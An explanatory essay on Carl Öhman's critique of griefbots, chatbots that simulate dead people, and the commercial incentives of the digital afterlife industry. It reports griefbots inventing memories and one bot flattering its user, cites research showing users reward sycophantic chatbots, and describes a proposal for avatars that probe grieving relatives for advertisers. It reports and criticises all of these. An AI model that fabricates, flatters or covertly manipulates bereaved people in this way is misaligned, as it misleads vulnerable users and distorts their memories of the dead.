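# Carl Öhman on griefbots and AI simulations of the dead

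## Who Carl Öhman is and what he means by a simulation of the dead

A griefbot, or deadbot, is a chatbot built to imitate a particular dead person. Mourners type or speak to it, and it answers in something like that person's words, sometimes in a copy of their voice. It usually draws on the data the person left behind, such as messages, photos, recordings and profiles, which researchers call digital remains. Several companies now sell griefbots. Carl Öhman, a political scientist at Uppsala University in Sweden, published an early critique of that trade in 2017, before the technology behind today's products existed.

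Öhman completed his doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2020, supervised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and has worked at Uppsala since 2021. He wrote his two founding papers on the subject with Floridi. *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information* (2017) named the digital afterlife industry and examined how the pursuit of profit shapes what remains of a person online. *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018) proposed rules for that industry. Öhman's book *The Afterlife of Data* (2024) went beyond griefbots to cover all the data that the dead leave with technology companies, and who should control it.

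His later project, *Gods of Data*, compares AI systems to gods because, he argues, both give a personality to a society's accumulated knowledge. It is unclear whether the resulting book has been published. In October 2025, Uppsala University's *We buy a sense of security from machines* still described the book as a future result of the project. On his Young Academy of Sweden page, Öhman calls it his second book and gives the subtitle *An Atheist Critique of AI*, but no publisher or date.

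### How a griefbot works

Startups build these simulations from a dead person's emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026), and many also ask the customer to fill in a questionnaire about the person's character and memories. The Aeon essay *Are chatbots of the dead a brilliant idea or a terrible one?* distinguishes selective bots, which replay things the person really said, from generative bots, which produce new sentences.

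A selective bot is much like a search engine presented as a person. It compares the mourner's question with a store of passages or recordings and returns whichever fits best. The standard example is Fredbot. In 2018 the artist Amy Kurzweil digitised her grandfather's handwritten papers, and she and her father, the AI pioneer Ray Kurzweil, turned them into a chatbot that answered questions with passages from his own writing. Fredbot didn't invent words for the grandfather. But a bot of this kind has no material on subjects the person never wrote or spoke about, and it can still mislead, because it may present a genuine sentence as the answer to a question its author never heard.

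A generative bot runs on a large language model, an AI system that has learned to produce language from vast amounts of text. Roughly, it works like this:

1. The service gives the model a description of the dead person and samples of their writing. Some services also train the model further on the person's messages.
2. The mourner writes something, and the software adds it to the description, the samples and the conversation so far.
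3. The model works out which fragments of text are likely to come next, picks one, and repeats the step until it has a whole reply.
4. If the service offers speech, a second system reads the reply aloud in a cloned voice.

None of these steps checks whether the person held the opinion or lived through the event in the reply. The same process produces true and invented memories, and they look the same on the screen. The samples supply a writing style and whatever facts they happen to contain, and the model fills in the rest with plausible details.

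The same dead person can be simulated in both ways. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, made a chatbot of her friend Roman Mazurenko after he died. The first Roman Bot was selective, and later versions were generative.

### Two researchers try it on themselves

The most useful hands-on evidence comes from *Synthetic afterlives* (2025), by the media scholars Jenny Kidd of Cardiff University and Eva Nieto McAvoy of King's College London. They spent about two days with each of four commercial services, using their own data. For the two archival services, HereAfter and Almaya, they recorded 20 audio or video memories each. They gave Séance AI, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, their WhatsApp messages and emails, and gave You, Only Virtual the same texts plus some long voice notes. They played the bereaved with Séance AI and people preparing for their own deaths with the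 other three.

HereAfter and Almaya kept the original recordings intact and used AI only to organise and find them. Both services sorted a life into set categories, such as childhood or work in HereAfter, and the two researchers thought this limited how freely a user could tell a story. They found the results too flat and tame. Using Almaya felt more like browsing an archive than having a conversation.

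The generative services failed in stranger ways. You, Only Virtual asked for a character sketch, and one of the researchers typed that she was funny, kind, energetic and driven. The bot then kept repeating the phrase. It also slipped between "I" and "she", and the intended listener of one cloned voice found it too posh, with the wrong accent. Séance AI copied the tone of whichever file it had, so it was stiff and formal with the emails and full of emojis and exclamation marks with the WhatsApp messages. It could not move between these registers as a person does without thinking. It asked for the cause of death, then steered away from the subject, and it used cheerful emojis about a drowning. The services sometimes made up memories.

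A bot also flattered its user. In an exchange reproduced in *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025), the user writes that she misses the dead person, and the bot replies that it misses her too and is always ready with encouragement.

Kidd and Nieto McAvoy were openly sceptical of the services before they began, and they were not grieving, so their unease is weak evidence of how a widow would feel. But they were testing copies of themselves, which made them unusually well placed to catch false memories. Language models have improved a great deal since they took their screenshots in September and October 2024, and newer ones are probably much less clumsy. Invention is harder to fix, because even a more fluent model has no information about an afternoon in 1987 that nobody wrote down, and can only output either a guess or a statement that the information is missing.

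Customers may not mind when the bots guess. Hulick (2026), in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, reports a small study suggesting that emotional fit matters more than accuracy in making these bots feel real. The 2026 magazine feature *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a family whose experience fits this finding, though it is only one case. Jason Gowin, a comedian who is still alive, used You, Only Virtual to make a copy of himself after a cancer diagnosis. When his ten-year-old son asked "Robo-Dad" how old he was, it wrongly answered 14, but the boy still chats with it a few times a week.

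### Project December and HereAfter AI in 2026

These two products sit at opposite ends of the market, and the main difference between them is who supplies the material.

With Project December, a service built by the game designer Jason Rohrer, the mourner creates the simulation. The service is best known through one customer, Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian whose fiancée, Jessica Pereira, died in 2012 at 23. Eight years later, as the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported in 2021, he opened the site's page for custom bots, typed in her full name, and began building a "Jessica" on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. According to the magazine *Spiegeloog*, the service costs $5, and users fill in a questionnaire about the person's name, age, hobbies and memories and provide old text messages. Jason Fagone, the *Chronicle*'s reporter, told Apple News that a custom bot needs only a little seed text.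 The software then imitates the style of the sample. Felton (2021), in *Project December*, notes that it also adds some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

Project December probably still operates, though the evidence is thin. Rohrer's website lists it as "Available now", but he last updated that page in December 2024. The software directory G2 still had an entry for it, *Projectdecember Reviews*, in March 2026, but directories often keep entries for discontinued products.

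HereAfter AI, which the journalist James Vlahos launched in 2021, starts from a living person. An automated interviewer offers hundreds of prompts about topics such as childhood, work and relationships. The user answers the ones they choose aloud and can add photos. Relatives the user has invited can then ask the app a question aloud and hear a matching story in the user's recorded voice, even after the user has died. HereAfter AI's *How does HereAfter work?* explains that the standard service requires the person to make the recordings in the app. The company will sometimes build a custom version from good recordings that somebody else made, so a family can occasionally start after a death.

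HereAfter was still on sale in Apple's App Store in April 2026. Its plans there cost between $3.99 and $7.99, or up to $199.99 as a single payment, and the app was rated 1.5 out of 5 by eight people. Each person who records needs a separate plan, while listeners pay nothing. The company promises to let customers download their recordings if it closes. This is easier for HereAfter to promise than for a generative service, since the recordings are most of what the customer paid for.

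### The 2017 map of the industry

Öhman and Floridi wrote before either product existed, when the field consisted of scattered small firms and a few large ones. The only systematic attempt to classify these firms was a short conference paper that proposed four types without explaining how they were derived.

Öhman and Floridi found 57 firms through a blog called The Digital Beyond, that conference paper, and the first 50 Google results for "digital afterlife service". Some firms sold more than one thing, so the list came to 72 products and services. They sorted these into 14 groups of similar offerings, putting every form of posthumous email together, for example, and then merged the groups into four types.

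| Type | What the service does | Examples in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Information management | Helps people settle what happens to passwords, files and accounts after a death | Everplans, Google's inactive account manager |
| Posthumous messaging | Delivers messages that the user prepared, once the user has died | Heavenote |
| Online memorials | Gives mourners a page on which to remember someone | Facebook's memorial profiles |
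| Re-creation services | Use personal data to generate new content that imitates a dead person's social behaviour | Eter9, Eterni.me |

This method is fine for finding out what kinds of service exist. It cannot show how big each kind is, because a firm with a handful of users counts the same as Facebook, and a single English search phrase will miss firms that advertise in other languages.

The last row of the table is what Öhman means by a simulation of the dead, a service that can "generate new content". He and Floridi use this ability to distinguish re-creation services from messaging services, which pass on what the person made. By that test, Project December is clearly a re-creation service. HereAfter is not, even though it talks back, because it plays only what somebody recorded, which makes it closer to posthumous messaging. These classifications apply their definition to newer products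 and are not Öhman's own. The distinction matters for his arguments about re-creation because objections to inventing words for the dead do not automatically apply to a machine that replays what they recorded.

The industry as a whole has a stricter definition. Öhman and Floridi set three criteria, and an activity must meet all of them:

- **Production.** It produces a good or service. Private grief that leaves no record does not count.
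- **Commercialism.** It does so for profit. This leaves out religious communities, charities and memorial sites that people make for themselves.
- **Online use of digital remains.** It uses content that the dead person left online. This leaves out ordinary funerals, gravestones that play recordings, attempts to extend biological life, and services for dead pets.

A griefbot that a family builds for itself, and not for profit, therefore falls outside the industry, however lifelike it is. Fredbot looks like such a case. The boundary has become harder to draw now that families can use commercial tools. Doug Adams, a Californian in the same 2026 feature, took more than 100 of his late mother's TikTok videos and cloned her voice with tools from ElevenLabs. He makes no money from the result, but ElevenLabs sells the tools, so the definition, read literally, might well cover the company's share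 of the work but not his.

The third criterion causes a different problem, because a mourner can fill in a questionnaire entirely from memory, and the resulting bot may contain almost nothing that the dead person left online. One man in the feature spent $30 on Botify, a general companion app, and made a version of his dead cousin mostly by describing him. It is hard to say that such a bot uses digital remains in the 2017 sense, apart from any of the cousin's own pictures that went into it. This is a particular problem for Öhman and Floridi, since their ethical case rests on the data being part of the person, an "informational body".

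The examples of re-creation in Öhman and Floridi's 2017 paper predate today's language models and are much cruder than the software a mourner can use now. Virtual Eternity, which they call the first commercial attempt, started in 2012 and closed after attracting about 10,000 users. Eterni.me had around 33,000 people signed up for a test version. Eter9, a social network whose automated agents stay active when a user is offline or dead, had grown from 7,000 to 50,000 users in six months. Replika dates from the same period, though the paper does not discuss it.

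The current number of users is hard to establish. The founder of You, Only Virtual, one of the better-known firms, puts its users only in the thousands. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* counts more than half a dozen ready-made platforms and reports that developers across the field have spoken of millions of users. Both could be true if most people use a general companion app, as the man with the cousin did. In 2017 Öhman and Floridi observed that the technology giants had stayed out of re-creation, "for obvious reasons". Microsoft has since patented a way to recreate people, including the dead, as interactive avatars. Meta holds a patent on simulating a dead user's social media activity but says it has no plans to use it.

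## How profit can distort the dead and exploit mourners

Öhman's economic argument, from his 2017 paper with Floridi, starts with Karl Marx. Marx called human work living labour and the things it produces dead labour. A saw is dead labour because somebody made it, and so is a spinning wheel made with the saw. Neither earns its owner anything until a person uses it or buys it, so an owner who has invested in many tools has to find people to work them or go bankrupt. Marx compared capital to a vampire, which "lives only by sucking living labour".

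Öhman and Floridi apply this to digital remains in roughly five steps:

1. A person's messages, photos and posts are the product of things that person did, so they count as dead labour.
2. A firm that uses these remains to make money is using them as capital.
3. Capital earns only while living people work on it or attend to it. Some firms charge customers to interact with the remains. A free service such as Facebook sells its visitors' attention to advertisers.
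4. The firm therefore gains from more interaction between the living and the dead, whatever that interaction is like.
5. People interact more with a version of the dead that appeals to them, so the firm also gains from showing that version, accurate or not.

The first four steps don't really depend on Marx's ideas, and anyone who has run a website would accept them. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, which the paper supports with a thought experiment and an analogy.

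Öhman and Floridi imagine two firms competing in the same market, one displaying the most accurate version of a dead person and the other the most "consumable" one. They ask which is likely to do better and answer that it is the second, though they acknowledge this may sound cynical. They compare this to the photos that people in some countries put on tombstones. Families pick a happy moment far more often than a realistic picture from the last stage of life.

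The tombstones are an awkward example, because those families improve the dead without any help from a technology company. Öhman and Floridi accept this, but argue that business adds a second motive to sentiment. A bigger problem is that they never define "consumable". If it means whatever sells best, the second firm wins by definition and the example predicts nothing. To test whether customers prefer a more consumable version of the dead, the word would need a more specific meaning, such as kinder or more talkative than the person was.

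Öhman and Floridi's most specific example is Eter9, a social network whose automated agents, called Niners, copied a user's behaviour. Eter9 also programmed Niners to seek out other users on their own, since more connections meant more activity on the site. An unsociable user would therefore leave behind a Niner more outgoing than they had been. The example is good because it makes clear how the copy differs from the person and who gains. But they inferred the difference from the way Niners worked, and did not compare a real user with their Niner. The outgoing default might also be due as much to crude software as to a business plan.

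Their other cases are milder. Heavenote, a posthumous messaging service, offered 30 seconds of video for free and ten minutes to premium customers, and used about a quarter of its screen to promote upgrades. Some memorial sites added background music, pictures of doves and, without the family asking, affectionate headings. Öhman and Floridi expect the danger to grow with the amount of personal data a service holds. A service that re-creates a whole personality has far more to distort than a company that passes on bank passwords. By that reasoning, today's griefbots carry the most risk.

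### Do mourners prefer a flattering version?

Outsiders can't easily check which kind of firm wins, because companies don't seem to publish usage data. Reinboth (2024) reported that two researchers had so much trouble finding griefbot users to study that one doubted many mourners used the technology. Two later studies, with different people and methods, offer some evidence of what mourners want.

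For *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan of Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a griefbot for at least a month. They recruited the participants on social media and spoke to each for 40 minutes to an hour. Twenty had lost a parent or grandparent. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, at least some of the time.

These users did much of the distorting themselves. One left her family's private troubles out of what she told the bot about her grandmother. Another said she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern sides, because she didn't want him to be like that, yet she told the bot off when it didn't sound like him. She wanted it to have her father's manner but a better character, and a firm that hoped to keep her as a customer would have a reason to provide both. The software then reinforced users' choices by repeatedly returning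 the memories they had chosen to enter.

This fits Öhman's view of what customers want, but Li and Lan did not examine how companies respond to those wants. They also did not interview mourners without chatbots for comparison, so it is unclear how much the bots added to people's usual tendency to idealise the dead. They warn that recruiting online may have attracted people already comfortable with the technology, which could explain why most of them felt positive about it.

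Hulick covered the other study, a small one from the University of Colorado Boulder, in *Science News* in July 2026. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave 16 bereaved people, aged 22 to 50, about 20 minutes with each of two chatbots based on the same dead person. One spoke as the person, and the other described them in the third person. Behind the scenes, a researcher copied each message into ChatGPT, lightly edited the answer and pasted it into a Zoom chat, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

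Participants generally found the first-person bot more believable, and they judged both bots more by tone than by facts. One man's bot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and after that the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman recognised her grandmother in the endearment "mija", but other Spanish phrases spoiled the effect a little.

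Someone can care more about tone than facts without preferring flattery. The man with the stepfather, for example, wanted more accuracy, of a kind that a list of biographical facts can't supply.

Better evidence for Öhman comes from a single participant, whose grandmother used to talk at her without ever having a dialogue. The third-person bot happened to do the same. The participant found it the closer likeness, but it gave her recognition and no comfort. In her case the more accurate bot was not the more appealing one, and it is hard to imagine many people paying for it.

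Everyone in the study said they would use the technology again, according to CU Boulder, though almost all of them worried about how it would affect their grieving relatives. But each had only one session, with a research prototype that was not for sale, so the study offers evidence about what users like but little evidence about how companies respond to it. Manning advises designers to replicate a relationship rather than a person, as quoted in Bucket List Community News. That is sensible if the aim is to comfort the mourner, but on Öhman's argument it is also the source of the problem, because only the mourner is a customer.

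Research on ordinary chatbots gives more direct evidence of the incentive. Columbia Journalism Review describes a paper in *Science* which found that users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again. The researchers called this a "perverse incentive" for developers. Flattering the user is not quite the same as flattering the dead, but a simulated mother who approves of everything her daughter does would do both. The bot in Nieto McAvoy's article, which was always encouraging, shows what that might look like.

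### Memories that came from the software

A griefbot can also mislead people when nobody is trying to profit from the error. One of Li and Lan's participants showed her simulated grandmother an old photo. The bot replied that it had been windy that day and that the girl had refused to wear her scarf, wrapping it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up.

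Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the harm in such cases mnemonic distortion. A bot's misrepresentations enter a mourner's memory and later help shape the mourner's idea of the person. At worst, the invented material replaces the real memories. Ward makes this argument in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (November 2026), and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarizes it.

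Ward traces the problem to what she calls boundary conflation, meaning that a griefbot's genuine and invented answers look alike. She compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Much of it matches what you already know, so you trust the parts that are new to you, and you can't tell from the page that some of those are false.

Mourners are badly placed to catch the errors. People tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models and to trust a source more when it responds to them, and grief can impair thinking. Mourners who only want to feel close to the dead can still be misled. Someone who asks a simulation of their father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, which a photograph couldn't have given them.

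Ward accepts that human memory is already unreliable. Hearing a brother's version of a childhood holiday, for example, can change how you remember it. But she claims that griefbots add a distinctive risk, and that this risk depends on how companies design them.

This harm can occur without a profit motive, and the false memories need not be flattering. The scarf story is harmless enough in itself. But profit could affect which design a company chooses. A service could label which sentences are based on the dead person's own messages and which the model made up. These labels would interrupt the conversation, quite possibly when it felt most real. If the Colorado participants are typical, many customers would mind the interruption more than the error, and a firm that added labels might lose business to one that didn't. A company could test this version of the two-firm example by giving labels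 to half its customers and seeing who stays.

### Subscriptions, advertising and grief

The incentive to increase interaction also affects the living. Öhman and Floridi discuss earlier research on parents who made online memorials for their dead children and often kept writing on them for years. The researchers thought the web might be prolonging the parents' grief. Öhman and Floridi blame the way businesses use the web. Their evidence does not establish this, because they do not compare commercial memorials with non-commercial ones, and a parent might write just as often on a page run by a charity.

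The strength of the incentive must also depend on how a company charges, which the 2017 paper largely leaves out. A griefbot company that takes a single payment up front gains nothing directly from further conversation, which adds to its computing costs. A company that charges by the month earns more the longer a customer stays, and a mourner who no longer needs the bot will probably cancel. Frequent visits are worth the most to a company that sells advertising, because advertisers pay for attention.

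Some of the marketing would suit a business that needs customers to stay. *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead* notes that You, Only Virtual promises "you never have to say goodbye". HereAfter AI, by contrast, charges for recording and not for listening, so its incentive is to please the people who record themselves before they die. Heavenote was in a similar position in 2016, when its advertising told customers that planning their digital afterlife would remind people how great they had been. Any resulting distortion comes partly from the customer's own vanity, and it is harder to say that the company has exploited a mourner.

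In August 2025, NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* looked at the prospect of advertising through griefbots, but named no griefbot that already showed mourners advertisements. The griefbot makers and advertising companies it interviewed said that using the dead to sell products repelled them. One interviewee, Alex Quinn, runs the parent company of StoryFile, which makes interactive video avatars. He asked why he would want his grandmother to say anything inauthentic, and added that it wouldn't do much for the company's reputation.

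Quinn was, however, "absolutely interested" in other ways to use griefbots for advertising. One was to put commercial breaks into the conversation, as television does. Another was to have the avatar find out what the mourner likes, for instance by asking about their favourite athlete and which jerseys they might like.

The questions seem worse than the commercial breaks, and Quinn's objection to an inauthentic grandmother ought to rule them out as well. The simulated grandmother may never endorse a product, but she has started asking about sportswear because an advertiser wants to know. A grieving grandson might also tell her things he would never put in a survey. This is very close to the Eter9 case, since the company would be deciding which topics the copy brings up.

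Advertisers have used dead people before. NPR cites a 1997 television commercial that showed Fred Astaire dancing with a vacuum cleaner ten years after his death. That commercial was aimed at strangers, whereas a griefbot would be talking to the dead person's family. Zohny (2025) discusses the risk of targeted advertising to a family in a dead relative's voice. James Hutson, an AI researcher at Lindenwood University, told NPR that "of course" companies will make money from griefbots this way, and that people will get used to it, as they did to commercials on streaming services they already pay for.

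One court case suggests that a simulated relative would be persuasive. In May 2025 the family of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead in a road rage incident in Arizona, used an AI avatar of him to give a statement at his killer's sentencing. The judge said he felt the statement was genuine and imposed the maximum sentence. The avatar may not have affected the sentence, and nobody was selling anything, but the judge responded this way even though he was a professional who knew the speaker was artificial.

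Advertising might also reach mourners through general chatbots, which most of the Fudan participants had used. The companies behind some of these chatbots now sell advertising. OpenAI's advertising trial passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A company like that would advertise to the bereaved by default unless it chose to exclude them.

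Öhman appears in *Eternal You*, a documentary about companies that simulate the dead, directed by Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2024 (Ornelas, 2024, *"Eternal You" Begs the Question on AI*). In Business Doc Europe's *Sundance World Cinema Doc Comp Eternal You by Hans Block Moritz Riesewieck*, Öhman comments on consciousness rather than profit, questioning the engineer Mark Sagar's attempts to replicate consciousness in a machine when nobody really knows how brains produce it. Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT, objects that capitalism now promises new humans as well as a new market, and says that this diminishes us.

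Öhman's doubt still matters commercially. According to BFI's *Eternal You*, Project December's founder Jason Rohrer says in the same film that there are "conscious entities lurking in there". He may well believe it, and a customer who believes it too has a reason to keep coming back whether or not the bot is helping, because stopping would feel like abandoning someone.

### What might restrain companies

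Öhman and Floridi concede that the productivity of digital remains is only one of many factors in a firm's market success, and that firms must balance it against the others, including regulation. They therefore do not expect firms to extract as much as possible from the dead.

Reputation is one of these, as Quinn said, and customers' own wishes are another. In the interview study *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, some people said that a bot that didn't match their memories would put them off, and one said it would seem ridiculous. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos describe a woman whose simulated mother had the right face and voice but lacked her "quirks and foibles". A company that removed every fault from its simulations would disappoint a customer like her.

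Competition could also help, since a rival can advertise that it does none of this. Öhman and Floridi cite a 2014 survey in which people were much happier for non-profit organisations than for companies to manage their data after death. Most would have preferred to have the data destroyed, which leaves little demand for either kind of provider.

These restraints should work best against things that customers notice and dislike. Quinn is probably right, for example, that an advertisement in a dead mother's voice would drive customers away. The restraints should work much less well against small improvements to her character, because customers compare the bot with their own memories, and Li and Lan's interviews suggest that those memories become more favorable as people use it. A competitor selling a more accurate bot would have to persuade a daughter that she misremembers her mother.

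## Why Öhman thinks a chatbot can wrong the dead

A daughter who misremembers her mother because of a griefbot has lost something herself. Öhman thinks the company may also have wronged the mother, although she is dead and will never find out. Öhman and Floridi argued for this in 2017, roughly as follows:

1. Personal data is part of a person, as a body is. It is not a possession, as a car is.
2. The data that remains when someone dies is therefore more like a corpse than an inheritance.
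3. Human dignity forbids people to use a corpse solely as a means of making money.
4. A firm that reshapes digital remains so that they sell better is using them in that way.
5. The firm therefore violates the dead person's dignity, even though the dead person cannot know about it.

The first step in Öhman's argument comes from Floridi, who calls a person's data their informational body. In his view, memories, biometric records, search history and social data make up who a person is, rather than just describing them. On this view, privacy is a right over one's own body, so someone who copies or alters your data without your agreement is doing something to you, and not only to your things.

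Öhman and Floridi draw on Marx to link this wrong to profit. In his manuscripts of 1844, Marx wrote that people put themselves into what they make, so that the product becomes a second, "inorganic" body. An employer who decides what workers make, and how, takes control of part of them, and Marx called the result alienation. Öhman and Floridi think alienation can also happen after death, when a company takes what someone wrote online and shapes it to suit the market.

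Most readers of Marx think his complaint is about property, which is a problem for Öhman and Floridi because the dead own nothing and nobody can underpay them. They also admit that Marx never worried about the "inorganic corpses" of workers. They respond that people put information about who they are into their products. In *An ethical framework for the digital afterlife industry*, they call a dead person's digital remains an "informational corpse". Marx explains why a firm would want to control these remains, and Floridi explains why this matters when the person is dead.

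The argument depends heavily on the word "solely" in step 3. Undertakers make a living from corpses and also alter them, closing the mouth and colouring the cheeks so that the dead look peaceful. Hardly anyone thinks this violates human dignity. Öhman and Floridi do not want to forbid all handling of digital remains, but they leave the question of which commercial uses are acceptable to later work. One difference between undertakers and griefbot companies may be that an undertaker does the job once and gains nothing by making the corpse so appealing that the family keeps coming back.

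### The Iceman and the open coffin

Öhman and Floridi's best-known illustration is Ötzi the Iceman, who died in the Alps more than 5,000 years ago and now lies in an Italian museum. Nobody puts a Santa hat on him to attract visitors at Christmas. Öhman and Floridi write that we wouldn't accept ghost tours of Tutankhamun's tomb either, although we don't believe in his gods. The age of these bodies matters because the hat seems wrong even though Ötzi has no grieving family to upset. With a recent corpse, a sceptic could say that we are only protecting the family's feelings.

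The example does not show that the hat is wrong because it makes money. The museum already sells tickets to see Ötzi, and the hat would be just as disrespectful if a visitor put it on him as a joke. The hat also makes him look ridiculous, whereas a griefbot company has good reason to make its subject look good.

Their other case is a real one from 2016, when the website Unilad published photos from an open-coffin funeral. The photographer had used a Snapchat filter to swap faces with the dead man and give him a dog's nose and ears. In under two days, readers shared the article more than 7,500 times and cast almost 46,000 votes on how bad this was. Although nobody had touched the body, Öhman and Floridi say the pictures repel us in the same way as a dog's nose on the corpse itself would, and they take this as a sign that the picture is part of the man.

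That is fair support for step 2, though some of the disgust may be on behalf of the other mourners. It is weaker support for step 4, because the photographer seems to have been joking and Unilad made its money from the outrage. Öhman and Floridi call the case extreme and acknowledge that Unilad is not a digital afterlife company.

### What *The Afterlife of Data* adds

Reviewers disagree about how much of Öhman's 2024 book concerns griefbots. *The Telegraph*, quoted on the University of Chicago Press's page for the book, called it mostly an exploration of such technologies. But Ings (2024), in *Will the photo of your lost loved one be replaced by a chatty robot?*, writes that Öhman really wants to press the question of who owns the data. Ings's reading fits Öhman's comments to Ronquist years earlier in *Death in the Age of Virtual Immortality*. Öhman, then a doctoral student, doubted that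 avatars and chatbots would ever be a huge commercial success and was more afraid of Facebook owning a large part of history.

In the book, Öhman is also more relaxed about simulations than the corpse comparison might suggest. Ings writes that Öhman thinks they seem uncanny only because death does, and that people may get used to them as they did to keeping a photograph of a lost love on the mantelpiece. According to *Beyond the Data*, 421's review of the 2026 Spanish edition, Öhman doesn't mind technology that lets mourning go on forever, and objects only to companies that exploit the mourners. In *What happens to our digital remains after we die?*, Wink reports that Öhman calls the idea that a person's mind could live on in a computer "nonsense".

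Shilton (2024), in *Data, Death, and What Comes Next*, found the corpse comparison convincing. She was less sure of Öhman's forecasts, such as platforms where huge numbers of bots post indefinitely on behalf of dead users.

Ings begins his review with the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who asked people to throw his body over the city wall for the dogs, since he wouldn't be around to care. Ings takes our revulsion at this to show that the dead can be wronged. This is weak evidence, because a friend who gave Diogenes a decent burial would have been ignoring his wishes, and the revulsion may have more to do with our own feelings than with anything we owe him.

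Ings also points out that people who burn their dead, bury them or leave them to vultures all feel they have acted with respect. This suggests that respect depends heavily on custom, and there is no settled custom for digital remains. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) suggests that where people already commune with their ancestors, as in parts of East Asia, an AI ghost may feel like a natural extension of remembrance. Öhman and Floridi accept that ideas of dignity vary between cultures. But then the same griefbot could be an insult in one family and an act of devotion in another, and a company would have to know how each family would see it.

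Öhman's model for handling remains well is Max Brod, who published Franz Kafka's manuscripts even though Kafka, his friend, wanted him to destroy them. As Ings tells it, Brod decided that the interests of "Kafka", the person who consists of information, outweighed those of Franz, the friend who had died. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper, in which dignity means controlling one's own identity, because Kafka tried to control what became of his work and Öhman sides with the man who overruled him. If a dead person's interests can differ from what they asked for, someone has to decide what those interests are, and a griefbot company could claim to know them as easily as Brod did.

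### Can anyone harm a person who no longer exists?

Dakota Digital Academy's *Ghostbots* applies to griefbots an old argument that the dead cannot be wronged. Its premise is that something can be bad for a person only if the person can experience it. Its conclusion is that, because the dead experience nothing, neither the making of a bot nor anything the bot does can be bad for them.

Öhman and Floridi reject the assumption. They think a company that secretly reads your messages violates your dignity even if you never find out, and that people likewise keep their dignity after death. In the book, according to Wink, Öhman draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Disappointment has to be felt, but a person can be betrayed without feeling it, because betrayal is a fact about how one person has treated another.

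This works well for a husband who never learns of his wife's affair, because he is still alive to be betrayed. A dead man isn't, but Öhman argues that he still exists as a person. Öhman told Ronquist that "the body and the conscience can die, but a person still lives", and he distinguished existing from being alive, which requires consciousness. The book defines a person as "the narrative object that we refer to when speaking of someone" in the third person. Wink's notes connect this to the philosopher Patrick Stokes, who separates the self, which ends at death, from the person, who remains in what others know and say.

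That saves the argument only if a narrative object can be a victim. Sherlock Holmes is also a narrative object, and writing a bad sequel doesn't wrong him. Öhman could reply that a dead person's story, unlike Holmes's, came from a real self. That is true, but the self no longer exists.

A less demanding reply than Öhman's draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that people have interests that outlast them. On this view, the victim is the woman who was once alive and cared how others would remember her. A company that has her simulation praise a politician she loathed defeats that interest, much as a son does when he breaks a promise he made at her deathbed. This reply does not require believing that she is made of information. But it covers only people who had such interests, and Diogenes apparently did not.

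Öhman and Floridi also say that taking control of someone's informational body is an aggression against humanity as such. This may be their most defensible argument, since it would explain what is wrong with Ötzi's hat without proving that anyone has harmed Ötzi. But by relying on it, they would give up much of the claim that the dead man is the victim. 421's reviewer, who otherwise agrees that digital remains are not property, thought that giving them a dignity comparable to a living person's might be excessive.

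### Is a flattering bot worse than a flattering photograph?

Ronquist asked Öhman whether people have always beautified death. Öhman answered that the scale is new. He said that so much of our communication is now recorded that there is far more original material to manipulate, and that the threat to our identity goes well beyond relatives "choosing the prettiest picture of us to go in our obituary".

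Scale explains why a distortion might be larger, but not why it would become a wrong. A better reply, which is not Öhman's, is that a gravestone photograph is selective but true, because the woman did smile like that on one afternoon. A generative bot produces sentences she never said, and the mourner often can't tell them from the ones she did.

A story from the book illustrates the difference. A teenager whose father had died ten years earlier found his father's best run stored in an old Xbox racing game and could race against it. Wink notes that the son preserved the run by never beating the record. The game replayed a lap the father had driven and added nothing to it.

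If this reply is right, though, a bot wrongs the dead by inventing things about them, whether or not the inventions are flattering. A bot that made a kind woman cruel would wrong her at least as much as one that made her kinder, and a service such as HereAfter, which replays only what the person recorded, would be no worse than the gravestone. The profit motive would then matter mainly because it makes invention more likely.

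### Bots that families make for love

Öhman and Floridi exclude non-profit activities from the industry they criticise, and step 4 concerns only firms that want to sell something. Step 1 is broader, because if altering someone's data without their control is like altering their body, it is hard to see why it would be harmless when a relative does it for free.

A griefbot built by Yu Jialin, a Chinese programmer, is a good test of whether a chatbot can wrong the dead. Yu modelled it on his grandfather, using old photographs, letters and text messages, partly so that his grandmother could talk to her husband again. He regretted past quarrels with his grandfather, apologised to the bot, and later said, "I think my grandfather forgave me in the end". He didn't tell the rest of the family, because they might have thought it disrespectful.

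Nobody made a sale here, but the chatbot still changed the grandfather seriously, because it expressed forgiveness he had not given. One could reply, though Öhman has not, that Yu Jialin was not using his grandfather solely as a means. Yu wanted forgiveness from that particular man, and it mattered because he respected him. That seems right about Yu's motives, but the forgiveness came from a machine he had built himself, and his motives don't change that.

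People can also have both personal and professional reasons for simulating the dead. Inside Higher Ed describes the performance artist Laurie Anderson, who collaborates with a chatbot based on the lyrics, interviews and writings of her late husband, Lou Reed. She says she doesn't think she is talking to him, only that people have styles that "can be replicated". Therapists might have other purposes, and *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) considers griefbots as tools for treating the bereaved rather than as consumer products. A therapist's good intentions would not settle whether simulating someone without their consent violates their dignity.

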